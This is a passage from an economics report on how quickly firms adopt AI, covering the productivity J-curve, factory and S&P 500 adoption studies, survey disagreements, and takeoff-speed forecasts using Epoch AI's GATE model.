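In 1891, steam was also still cheaper than electricity for large plants, and many power companies could not supply enough current. According to Atack and Bateman's figures, more than half of factories' motor capacity still ran on electricity the factories generated themselves in 1914. By 1919, 57% ran on purchased power. The productivity boom therefore began within about five years of power companies becoming the main supplier. The forty years between the first factory motor and the boom are a poor estimate of how long reorganisation takes, because engineers spent much of that time improving motors and building the power network.

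### Why experienced firms switch late

Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe modelled this transition in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007). In their model, a plant's productivity depends on how good its technology was when it opened and on how much its staff have since learned about using it. New plants have the latest technology but little experience with it. Atkeson and Kehoe set the speed of learning to match data on how American plants grow and decline as they age.

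An example shows why this slows the spread of a new technology. Suppose a firm has fully mastered the technology in its old plant, which produces 100 units a year. A plant with a new design could eventually produce 140, but it would start at 60% of that potential and improve by five percentage points a year. It would produce 84 units a year at first and take more than two years to overtake the old plant. The firm may sensibly wait, especially if an even better design is coming. But if the firm had mastered only half of the old technology, the old plant would produce 50 units a year, and the new plant would produce more from the first day.

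Atkeson and Kehoe's model reproduced the slow transition after the late nineteenth century, but only if firms started with a large stock of knowledge about the old technology. They concluded that later technological revolutions would not necessarily take as long.

Firms build up know-how when technology changes slowly, because their plants stay open long enough for staff to master it. AI should therefore spread sooner in web design, where the tools change every few years, than in steelmaking, where staff may have decades of relevant experience. A factory that makes a new product, such as humanoid robots, has little old knowledge to lose, though its staff still have a lot to learn.

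### How unmeasured investment distorts productivity

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain how reorganisation affects official statistics. Statisticians calculate total factor productivity by comparing output with measured labour and capital. When staff redesign a firm's processes, their hours count as an input but the new processes don't count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, the new processes help produce goods but don't count as capital, so statisticians attribute the extra output to productivity. The error plotted over time looks roughly like a J.

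Suppose a company has 100 staff, who each produce $100,000 of services a year. It buys an AI system at a negligible price and spends three years reorganising around it. The reorganisation takes 40 staff-years of work, worth $4 million. From the fourth year, the same staff produce $12 million of services a year instead of $10 million.

| Year | Staff on redesign | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | True productivity |
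|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 million | $0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9 million | $1 million | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | $8 million | $2 million | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | $9 million | $1 million | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | $12 million | $0 | 120 | 109 |

True productivity rises by less than measured productivity in year 4 because the redesign is a kind of capital, and so counts as an input. If the company needs it to earn 25% a year, or $1 million, to cover interest and the gradual ageing of the new methods, then inputs total $11 million, including $10 million of labour. True productivity is therefore 12/11 of its original level, or about 9% higher.

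For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error in productivity growth. With one kind of technology, it is

true growth − measured growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the unmeasured investment that goes with each dollar of measured investment in the technology, and s is that measured investment as a share of output. The investment grows at rate g_I, and the capital it has built up grows at rate g_K.

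If companies spend 2% of output on AI, and each dollar requires another $2 of reorganisation, the reorganisation equals 4% of output (m × s). While investment grows at 30% a year and the capital stock at 20%, official productivity growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. If investment later stops growing while the capital stock still grows at 10%, official productivity growth is 0.4 points too high. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms are still reorganising.

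### Measuring what accountants leave out

Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer m from share prices. If firms with an extra $1 of computers are worth $3 more on average, investors seem to be paying for another $2 of assets that came with the computers, such as trained staff and better processes. A 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computers was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value. The standard error was about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20.

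In the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. The estimate covers the intangible capital that accompanies computer hardware and software in general, so it does not measure the effect of AI. The gap is in the level of productivity and built up over many years. If it built up evenly from 1961, when the data in the 2018 draft begin, official figures understated productivity growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

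The 15.9% figure is uncertain because Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose a range of plausible values for software's m instead of estimating it. Share prices are an imperfect guide to intangible capital because they also reflect market power and investors' optimism.

Part of the premium investors pay may also reflect the convex adjustment costs discussed earlier, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat as one form of intangible investment. A forecast that included both adjustment costs and intangible investment in full could therefore count the same staff training twice.

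Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied a similar method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They estimated the value of software directly and included research and organisational capital, such as management systems. In the United States, unmeasured investment linked to software made official productivity growth up to 1.4 percentage points too low. When they included all three kinds of intangible capital, the gap reached 1.6 points in 2019. In Germany and Britain, the software effect was mostly below 0.4 points, and in France and Japan it was close to zero.

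Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms rely on software that American companies develop, and are more reluctant to reorganise around it. If so, those firms may also be slow to benefit from AI. Alternatively, American share prices may reflect the market power of a few large technology companies, which the method would wrongly count as intangible capital.

The country estimates are rough. Bounfour and colleagues did not have complete software records for each firm, so they estimated most of a firm's software from its industry average. When a country's result implied negative unmeasured investment, they usually replaced it with an average from all five countries.

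The American data also don't show the later part of the J, in which measured growth overshoots. Bounfour and colleagues point out that official productivity growth has since risen, from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle to 2.1% a year since late 2019. This rise is consistent with their explanation, but it is weak evidence because the pandemic disrupted the economy in so many ways.

### Late gains and hidden gains

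The J-curve combines two separate claims. Gains come late because firms need time to reorganise, and they are partly hidden because statisticians do not count reorganisation as investment. Only the time needed to reorganise slows real change. In the worked example, correcting the statistics raises measured productivity in year 2 from 80 to 100, but customers still receive a fifth less than before. They would benefit sooner only if the company finished the redesign sooner. Likewise, revising the official level of American productivity up by 15.9% does not add any lorries or power stations.

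If measured productivity falls as firms adopt AI, forecasters who overlook hidden investment may conclude that the technology is useless just as companies are preparing to use it well. They could also mistake a useless technology for a promising one, because a company that spends three years reorganising around it would have the same poor figures at first. Robert Gordon argues that productivity growth is slow because digital technologies matter less than electricity and running water did. Weak growth alone can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be companies that put many staff on reorganisation and later produced much more with the same equipment.

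### Could AI reorganise firms itself?

AI may be able to do much of the redesign work that its own adoption requires, which electric motors could not do. It can write software that connects old systems, compare possible layouts in a simulation and prepare training for each employee. If AI did 30 of the 40 staff-years of work in the example, the redesign would cost far less and output would hardly dip. Other firms could then copy a successful design cheaply, whereas engineers had to work out the redesign of each electrified factory separately.

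AI can also pay off before a firm reorganises. An electric motor that turned a factory's existing shafts saved some of the cost of power, which was a small part of a manufacturer's spending. An AI system that does an employee's job saves a wage, even if the rest of the firm stays the same. Similarly, a humanoid robot could work at an existing machine without a new factory layout. Early uses of AI could therefore be much more profitable than early uses of electric motors.

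Some of the work takes time no matter how cheap AI becomes. Suppose a redesign takes 24 months: 12 for analysis, software and training, six for negotiations and approvals, and six for trial runs. If AI cut the first 12 months to one, the project would still take 13 months. The company could save more time by starting the trials early, with staff checking the AI's decisions while the old process continued.

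Trust in an AI system is slow to build where mistakes are rare but serious. To be 95% confident that the system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 cases, a firm needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one. A call centre might handle that many in a day, but a hospital that performs an operation ten times a week would need almost six years. Fifty such hospitals could finish in about six weeks if they used the same system and shared their records. Every major change to the AI could require new tests.

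Firms also need to know who pays when an AI system approves a bad weld or recommends the wrong dose. Until insurers and courts settle this, a cautious firm will have a person check each decision, which limits how much work the AI can do. A company that makes AI systems could speed up adoption by accepting liability for their mistakes, but it would want to limit the uses it covered.

Tacit knowledge, which people use but have never written down, is another obstacle. A mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its sound. An AI system with a microphone could learn to do this too, but it would need recordings of bearings that later failed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote Alexander Kleiner, who moved from academic research to the robot maker iRobot in 2014. Most published research, including his own, had used a handful of test environments, while iRobot's products had to work in millions of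 different homes. Once many robots are in use, each can benefit from the others' data, so the delay is longest for the first users, who have the least data.

Conflict inside firms may be harder to resolve. The employees who know how the work is really done are often the ones AI would replace, so they have good reason not to explain it. Managers whose departments would shrink can delay the change by asking for more studies. Managers may have had less reason to resist electrification, which took away fewer of their jobs. AI could produce a reorganisation plan in an afternoon, but executives would still have to persuade or overrule the people affected. Offering those people job guarantees or a share of the savings would make cooperation more likely but reduce the gain to shareholders.

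### Could new firms avoid the delay?

A new company can design its work around AI from the start because it has no old layout to replace and no departments to defend. This advantage seems to matter, since electrification moved fastest in industries that were already building new plants. Competition from new companies could also force established ones to settle their internal disputes.

But a new company has to find customers, obtain licences and gather data that its older rivals already have. If AI-based entrants start with 1% of a market and double their share each year, they need 5.6 years to reach half of it. They may grow faster in software, where they can rent computers and serve customers anywhere, than in steelmaking or electricity generation, where they have to wait for plants to be built. Established firms can also avoid some internal resistance by setting up separate AI-based divisions.

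In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, inexperience is mainly what holds new plants back. AI could reduce this disadvantage if it had already learned from similar plants elsewhere. In the earlier example, a new plant that started at 80% of its potential instead of 60% would produce 112 units a year from its first day, which is more than the experienced plant produces, so the owner would have much less reason to wait.

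A delay of one to three years therefore seems plausible for office work whose quality firms can check quickly, and five years or more for dangerous work with few cases to learn from. These estimates are judgements, because no past technology could do so much of the reorganisation itself.

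## What firms that adopted AI have experienced

The most detailed evidence on how adopting AI affects a firm comes from American factories and predates ChatGPT. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected it with the US Census Bureau and report it in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. One of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, had earlier helped develop the J-curve model.

### American factories before ChatGPT

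In 2021, the Census Bureau asked factory managers whether they used AI for jobs such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they had particular technologies, such as cameras that recognise faulty parts. It defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a goal that people have set. It asked about ordinary statistical forecasting separately so that managers would not count it as AI. About 23% of factories used some AI, but only about 8% of production relied on it.

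McElheran and colleagues analysed about 28,500 of these factories. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017 with the same firms in 2012, when they assume almost none used AI. The AI they studied was not generative and could not carry out long tasks on a computer, as current AI agents can.

The index of AI use combines each factory's answers. The table shows how much lower productivity was for each extra standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of AI use.

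| Comparison | Productivity loss |
|---|---|
| Similar factories in 2021 | 1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | 2% |
| Factories whose AI use depended on in-house expertise, 2021 | 44% |

Comparing factories that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't probably understates the loss, because well-run factories are more likely to adopt AI. Comparing each firm with its own past removes lasting differences in management, but other things may also have changed in the firms that adopted AI.

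McElheran and colleagues got their largest estimate by looking for something that affected productivity only through AI use. They chose whether managers had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Factories without this barrier used slightly more AI (0.083 standard deviations) and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI caused the whole difference, one standard deviation more AI use would cut output per worker by 54%, or productivity by 44% after allowing for differences in equipment.

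This method multiplies the 6% gap, and any error in it, by about 12. Managers who say they lack AI expertise may be the ones who have seriously considered using AI, and they may run better factories for other reasons. If those reasons made their factories 2% more productive, the method would wrongly attribute a loss of about 21% to AI.

McElheran and colleagues tested for this in factories that make small custom orders and in firms with a single factory, two groups where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. Expertise had no significant effect on productivity in either group, which is the expected result if the method works. However, neither test is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as 6%.

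Even if the 44% estimate is right, it applies only to the 3% or so of factories whose decision to use AI depended on expertise. Many of those factories had few digital records for AI to learn from. A loss of about 2% is a better guide to the typical adopter. In the April 2025 version, McElheran and colleagues put the larger estimate at about 60% and called their evidence causal. The December 2025 version more cautiously presents the estimate as one piece of evidence among several.

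Part of the loss could be a measurement error, since official data do not count reorganisation as investment. But factories that used more AI also held more half-finished goods, which suggests that production itself ran less smoothly. They bought more robots and employed fewer people. Older factories also dropped useful practices, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the loss in older factories, up from a third in the April 2025 version of their paper. These results rely on the same method as the 44% figure, so their direction is more believable than their size.

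### Young firms and old firms

Between 2017 and 2021, firms that had already adopted AI grew faster than others. For each extra standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8 percentage points more over the four years, sales by 0.5 points and sales per worker by 0.3 points.

This fits the rising part of the J-curve, but the gains are small and offset less than a fifth of what the average adopter had lost by 2017. They may also overstate AI's benefits, because the data include only firms that survived, and because some firms in the comparison group probably adopted AI after 2017 and were going through their own dip.

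The average combines very different results for young and old firms. The following figures are calculated from McElheran and colleagues' estimates, again for one standard deviation of AI use.

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0% |

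Firms younger than about 13 years had no dip. A 50-year-old firm lost 4% and had recovered none of it by 2021. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern supports Atkeson and Kehoe's argument that experience with an old technology makes a new one more costly to adopt.

Firms that planned to grow through new products and new markets also lost less, but firms that competed on low prices did not. Factories that made a few products in a continuous flow, which gives AI many similar cases to learn from, had a smaller loss that could not be distinguished from zero. Factories also seemed to benefit when other factories in the same firm used AI, so the loss to a large firm may be smaller than the loss at its first factory to adopt it.

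### Large companies since ChatGPT

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied about 500 of America's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2025. They used an AI model, GPT-5-mini, to score the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and used throughout its operations).

The share of companies with deep AI integration rose from 3.1% in 2022 to 11.4% in 2025. It rose from 13.5% to 50% among technology companies, and from 1% to 5.7% among companies outside technology and finance. The industries that would have to grow fastest in an industrial explosion were among the slowest to adopt AI.

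| Industry, 2025 | Use in production or deep integration | No sign of current use |
|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 77% | 0% |
| Energy | 9% | 55% |
| Capital goods, such as machinery | 6% | 24% |
| Utilities | 3% | 48% |
| Materials, such as metals and chemicals | 0% | 37% |

Annual reports are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Caterpillar, for example, has the lowest score every year, although it sells self-driving mining trucks. Still, the scores match other measures of AI use fairly well across industries, and their correlation with Census Bureau surveys is 0.76.

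Yu and colleagues found that profit margins followed a J-curve. Companies exploring or piloting AI had margins 1 to 3 percentage points lower than companies that had not adopted it, while those with deep integration had margins about 6 points higher. However, the dip was not statistically significant when the researchers compared companies in the same sector and year. Outside technology, the gain also depends on only 19 companies with deep integration.

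AI may not have caused the higher profits, because profitable companies can more easily afford to invest in it. Some companies also earn money by selling to the AI industry. Amphenol, which makes connectors for data centres, went from the lowest score in 2023 to the highest in 2025. Its profits probably come more from the data-centre building boom than from its own use of AI.

Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption overall and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. In their detailed estimates, companies outside technology that were exploring or piloting AI had about 4% lower revenue per employee than non-adopters, while those that had integrated it deeply had about the same. They suggest that companies may not yet have adjusted their staffing, or that work AI cannot speed up is slowing the rest.

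Adoption also made little difference to companies' capital spending, because most of them rent AI from cloud providers. They can therefore start using it without waiting for anything to be built, unless the providers run short of computing power.

### How quickly companies use more AI

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own records to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for organisations. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI as an employee or paid contractor. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, it rose almost fourfold, doubling about every four and a half months.

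AI use grew faster in early 2026 among both recent and long-standing customers. This suggests that better tools, or something else that affected everyone, mattered more than each customer's growing experience. But use was measured by the amount of text, which is a poor measure of value because a longer answer counts as more use even if it's no more helpful.

The listed companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at other listed companies. Companies that had previously spent more on research and administration were more likely to adopt it, which fits the idea that intangible capital makes AI more useful. Among otherwise similar companies, those with more buildings and equipment per employee were less likely to adopt it. Within companies, workers early in their careers sent the most messages, and the most common uses included writing documents,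 technical work and drafting messages.

### Why adoption surveys disagree

In October 2025, 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By late April 2026 the figure was 19.8%, and in December *Fortune* reported Census figures of about a quarter. Much of the rise to 19.8% came from a change in the question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, but since November 2025 it has asked whether they use it in any business function, including work such as accounting.

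Gallup surveys employees instead, most recently in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). For *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey asked companies about profits as well as AI use.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau, April 2026) | 19.8% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees that did so (Census Bureau, March 2026) | 35.3% |
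| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup, third quarter of 2026) | 53% |
| US employees who use it daily (Gallup, third quarter of 2026) | 16% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey, August 2026) | 37% |
| S&P 500 companies with AI in production or deeply integrated (Yu and colleagues, 2025) | 21% |

These figures can all be right. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a carmaker as one firm each, so its average mostly reflects small firms. Suppose one firm has 910 employees and nine others have ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. Employees may also use AI without their managers knowing, and someone who tried it twice last year counts as a user for Gallup but probably not for the Census Bureau.

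A larger share of companies report some effect of AI on profit in McKinsey's survey than the Census Bureau finds using AI at all, so McKinsey's respondents can't be typical of American firms. The survey's trend is more informative than its level. The share reporting an effect on profit has not risen, even though companies are using much more AI.

The share of companies that depend on AI is a much better measure of industrial change than the share of employees who have tried it, because it is closer to what this report calls embedding. By that measure, most large companies had made little progress by 2025.

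### Does AI already show in national productivity?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the American economy was moving from an investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace. From this, he calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

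Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was not convinced. He wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and saw no sign of it in the profit margins of S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics agreed with Brynjolfsson, because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment in that sector fell.

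In March, Furman agreed with Brynjolfsson that AI was raising productivity, according to aleximas's review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* But by November, he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in the same article that estimated the effect of the data-centre boom.

The newest data support the later judgement. US nonfarm business productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. This is well above the 1.4% average Brynjolfsson used, but below the 2.7% for 2025. It also equals the average that Bounfour and colleagues cite for the period since late 2019, the first three years of which came before ChatGPT. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but by only 0.3%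 in manufacturing, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

Executives' estimates also suggest that AI explains only part of the productivity growth in 2025. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other executives, according to a summary by aleximas. Their answers implied that AI had raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Even if the gain had been 0.8% across the whole economy, it would explain less than two-thirds of the 1.3-point increase that Brynjolfsson identified.

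People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. When the research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools in 246 programming tasks, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The 2025 study was small, and today's tools are much better, but the result is a reason to prefer measured output to users' own estimates.

### How long the dip lasts

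In older manufacturing firms, the dip lasted at least four years. The average adopter had not made up its losses by 2021, and nobody has yet observed when such firms break even. Current AI may shorten the delay because it can help with the reorganisation, but McElheran and colleagues' data cannot show by how much.

Individual office tasks can benefit much sooner. aleximas describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, and by 30–35% for less experienced staff. A whole company gains less because employees also do other work. If programmers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI doubles their speed at it, they finish the same work in 80% of the time and can produce at most 25% more.

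Larger studies have found little effect so far. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where AI should be useful. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on pay or working hours, although many workers used AI and some said it saved them over an hour a day.

The previous section suggested a delay of one to three years for office work that firms can check quickly. That may be right for a single department but looks optimistic for a large company, since revenue per employee had not risen three years after ChatGPT appeared. But few companies outside technology had integrated AI deeply for more than a year or two by then, and the data end before the rapid growth in use in 2026. Brynjolfsson describes a small group of users who already use AI agents to complete entire workflows in hours instead of weeks.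 If that becomes common, annual reports for 2026 and 2027 should show higher revenue per employee.

Outside technology and finance, the share of large companies that have deeply integrated recent AI tools has doubled about every 14 months since 2022. At that rate, half would have done so by late 2029. This extrapolation is rough and based on a few companies, and the industries that make machines, metals and electricity are further behind.

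Existing American factories are old, averaging 29 years in McElheran and colleagues' survey, so much of American industry has the kind of accumulated experience that made adopting AI disruptive. Expanding by converting these factories would probably begin with several years of disappointing output. New factories run by young firms could avoid most of that dip, but they would first have to be built.

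## What capital frictions do to forecasts of takeoff speed

Many forecasts of AI's effects leave out the disappointing first years of using AI in old factories and the time it takes to build new ones. How much this matters depends on how the forecasters measure takeoff speed, which is how quickly the world moves from AI with modest effects to AI with transformative effects. Some measure it by what AI can do, and others by how much the economy produces.

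Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy defines takeoff by AI's capability. Takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could do all of them. Takeoff could therefore end before most firms had adopted the AI.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The research group AI Impacts has used this definition to look for historical precedents. Even a slow takeoff would require output to grow by an average of 19% a year for four years, about six times the recent rate.

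Steady progress in AI can still produce a fast takeoff by this test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total output much until it is almost transformative. Suppose AI-driven production is 1% of world output and everything else grows at 3% a year. If AI-driven production triples every year, total output doubles over roughly the first four years, just before the first one-year doubling begins. If it grows tenfold every year, a one-year doubling begins after 13 months, when total output has risen by only about 15%.

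Physical production would almost certainly take off slowly by Christiano's test. Once robots can do nearly all industrial work, energy output would probably take five to seven years to double and more than two years to double again. A fast takeoff in output would therefore have to come from work that needs little new capital. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, cognitive work alone raises growth to 15.4% a year by 2030, which is too slow for output to double in four years.

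### How GATE connects computing to growth

Epoch AI's GATE model covers both capability and output. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and tries to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The model works as a loop:

1. The planner spends part of world output on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. This increases "effective compute", which is the amount of computing available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it.
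2. Some of the effective compute trains AI. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, in 2025. Once training passes a threshold, each tenfold increase lets AI do roughly another 15% of tasks, until it can do all of them.
3. The rest of the effective compute runs the trained AI as digital workers.
4. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, and the planner reinvests part of it.

GATE uses the production function from the first section, with α set to 0.35 and digital workers counted as labour alongside people. Doubling labour alone raises output by only 57%, so the planner also has to expand factories and equipment to get the full benefit of more digital workers.

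Epoch AI makes rapid expansion costly for both kinds of capital. If i is the investment rate, a is the adjustment timescale in years, and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise, the yearly cost as a fraction of the existing stock is

[(1 + ai)^χ − 1]/(χa)

For ordinary capital, χ is 2, which gives the quadratic cost described earlier, and a is one year (plausibly 0.5 to 2). For computing hardware, χ is 4 and a is two years. Epoch AI chose steeper costs for hardware because the chip supply chain is hard to expand. The table shows what the average unit would cost relative to its normal price.

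| Investment rate | Ordinary capital | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% a year | 1.25 times | 3.75 times |
| 100% a year | 1.5 times | 10 times |

The Epoch AI documentation overstates adjustment costs for ordinary capital. In its example, a firm spends as much as its whole capital stock in a year, with a timescale of one year, and loses about 70% of that spending to adjustment costs. Under the formula, the firm loses only 27%, and the other 73% becomes new capital.

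GATE's adjustment costs for computing hardware look too high given the data-centre boom. In 2026, the five largest builders are spending an amount equal to about 84% of the value of their capital stock. At GATE's default settings, this would buy hardware worth only a third of the stock, barely more than the 30% that wears out each year in the model. Actual computing power has grown faster than spending. The comparison is rough, because these companies also buy buildings and have taken a growing share of the world's chips, while GATE covers the whole world. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a lower χ or a shorter timescale would fit better.

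### Growth in GATE

When it released the model in March 2025, Epoch AI reported that automation raised growth to 2–20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) later reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, at the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do about 50–70%.

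Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's dates. It predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. To see whether missing frictions explained the speed, they added three:

- AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

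With all three, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still exceeded 30% around full automation. Potlogea and Ho do not give separate growth figures for investor uncertainty and labour frictions, but they do report how uncertainty affects investment. Weaker research incentives barely changed AI investment in the first year, while adding uncertainty cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

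Even 15% is far above what companies spend. In the default model, the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 65 times what the five largest data-centre builders spent that year. Potlogea and Ho treat this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they are not sure what explains the gap. A simpler explanation is that the factories needed to make $25 trillion worth of chips did not exist in 2025. GATE has no separate construction lag, so its planner can always get more chips immediately by paying more.

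GATE also has no intangible capital. Firms in the model do not have to redesign their work or retrain staff before using AI. They also do not need robots, because the model assumes that AI can do physical tasks without a body. All three omissions make early growth too fast. Leaving out technological progress beyond AI probably makes later growth too slow.

### Does the adjustment timescale matter?

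Epoch AI's list of the settings that matter most in GATE includes the computing power needed for full automation, how gradually AI takes over tasks before then, and how much research improves chips and algorithms. It does not include the adjustment timescale for ordinary capital.

A calculation with GATE's cost formula suggests why the timescale seems unimportant. The earlier estimates gave the fastest possible growth for an economy that reinvests everything. The table extends them to an economy that makes mostly capital goods and needs capital worth only 1.3 years of output.

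| Adjustment timescale | Capital worth 3 years of output | Capital worth 1.3 years of output |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment cost | 27% a year | 70% a year |
| 6 months | 24% | 60% |
| 1 year | 23% | 53% |
| 2 years | 20% | 45% |

Raising the adjustment timescale from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's range lowers growth by 4 or 5 percentage points in today's economy and by 15 in the faster economy. Adjustment costs therefore matter most for forecasts of growth around and after full automation, a period for which Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are likely to be poor. A forecaster who uses the model for the 2020s can almost ignore the timescale.

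### What two reviewers thought

The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and mostly praised it, especially for separating better chips, which improve only new hardware, from better algorithms, which improve all of it. Golub's main criticism was that GATE fixes how well AI and human work complement each other. AI might first make experienced staff more valuable by taking over routine tasks, then learn to replace them. Golub also called some of the adjustment-cost assumptions controversial and asked for a better justification of the assumption for ordinary capital. This seems right, since most of the evidence for that assumption comes from industries that grew slowly.

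The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the GATE model was much too slow. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was far less aggressive than Greenblatt's median forecast. Greenblatt argued that GATE in effect leaves out AI that works faster or better than people, including AI that could build chip factories much more quickly.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Golub was mainly concerned with how AI fits into the economy and Greenblatt with how quickly AI could improve itself. These questions are hard to separate in GATE because, as Potlogea and Ho note, the model cannot produce a sudden burst of software improvement without also producing absurdly high economic growth of more than 1,000% a year.

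### Can software outrun industry?

Davidson and Hadshar expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, to start before the industrial explosion and run faster at first. GATE rules out this separation between the two explosions.

Cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones because companies already have documents and computer records of how people do them, whereas recordings of physical work are expensive to collect. The technology for automating cognitive tasks also improves faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that chips double their performance per dollar about every two years, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years per doubling. A company can also run millions of copies of a better AI as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of robots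 even if it had a perfect design.

Recent evidence supports the first part of their argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in AI capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the world's most capable. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

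A sixfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency is like having six times as many chips without building a factory. GATE's default is 1.7-fold in the first year. Epoch AI chose a low figure because it expects progress towards automating all work to be slower than progress on particular benchmarks. It also assumes that algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, it would reach that limit in about five years, roughly the time it takes to build an advanced chip plant. But the limit is close to a guess, with a plausible range from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

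Progress may also be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted held-back results, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Faster AI progress does not prove that AI is already improving itself quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a jump in Anthropic's results and doubts that AI has made the company's researchers three times as productive. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or trained an unusually large model. Todd bases the larger-model explanation partly on the model's price, which was about five times higher. But Kaplan has said that outsiders usually overestimate the computing used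 to train Claude, which makes that explanation less convincing.

### Research needs chips too

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but speeds up AI progress as a whole by only 15–20%. Engineering is just part of the work, and researchers also need computing power to test most of their ideas and to train larger models.

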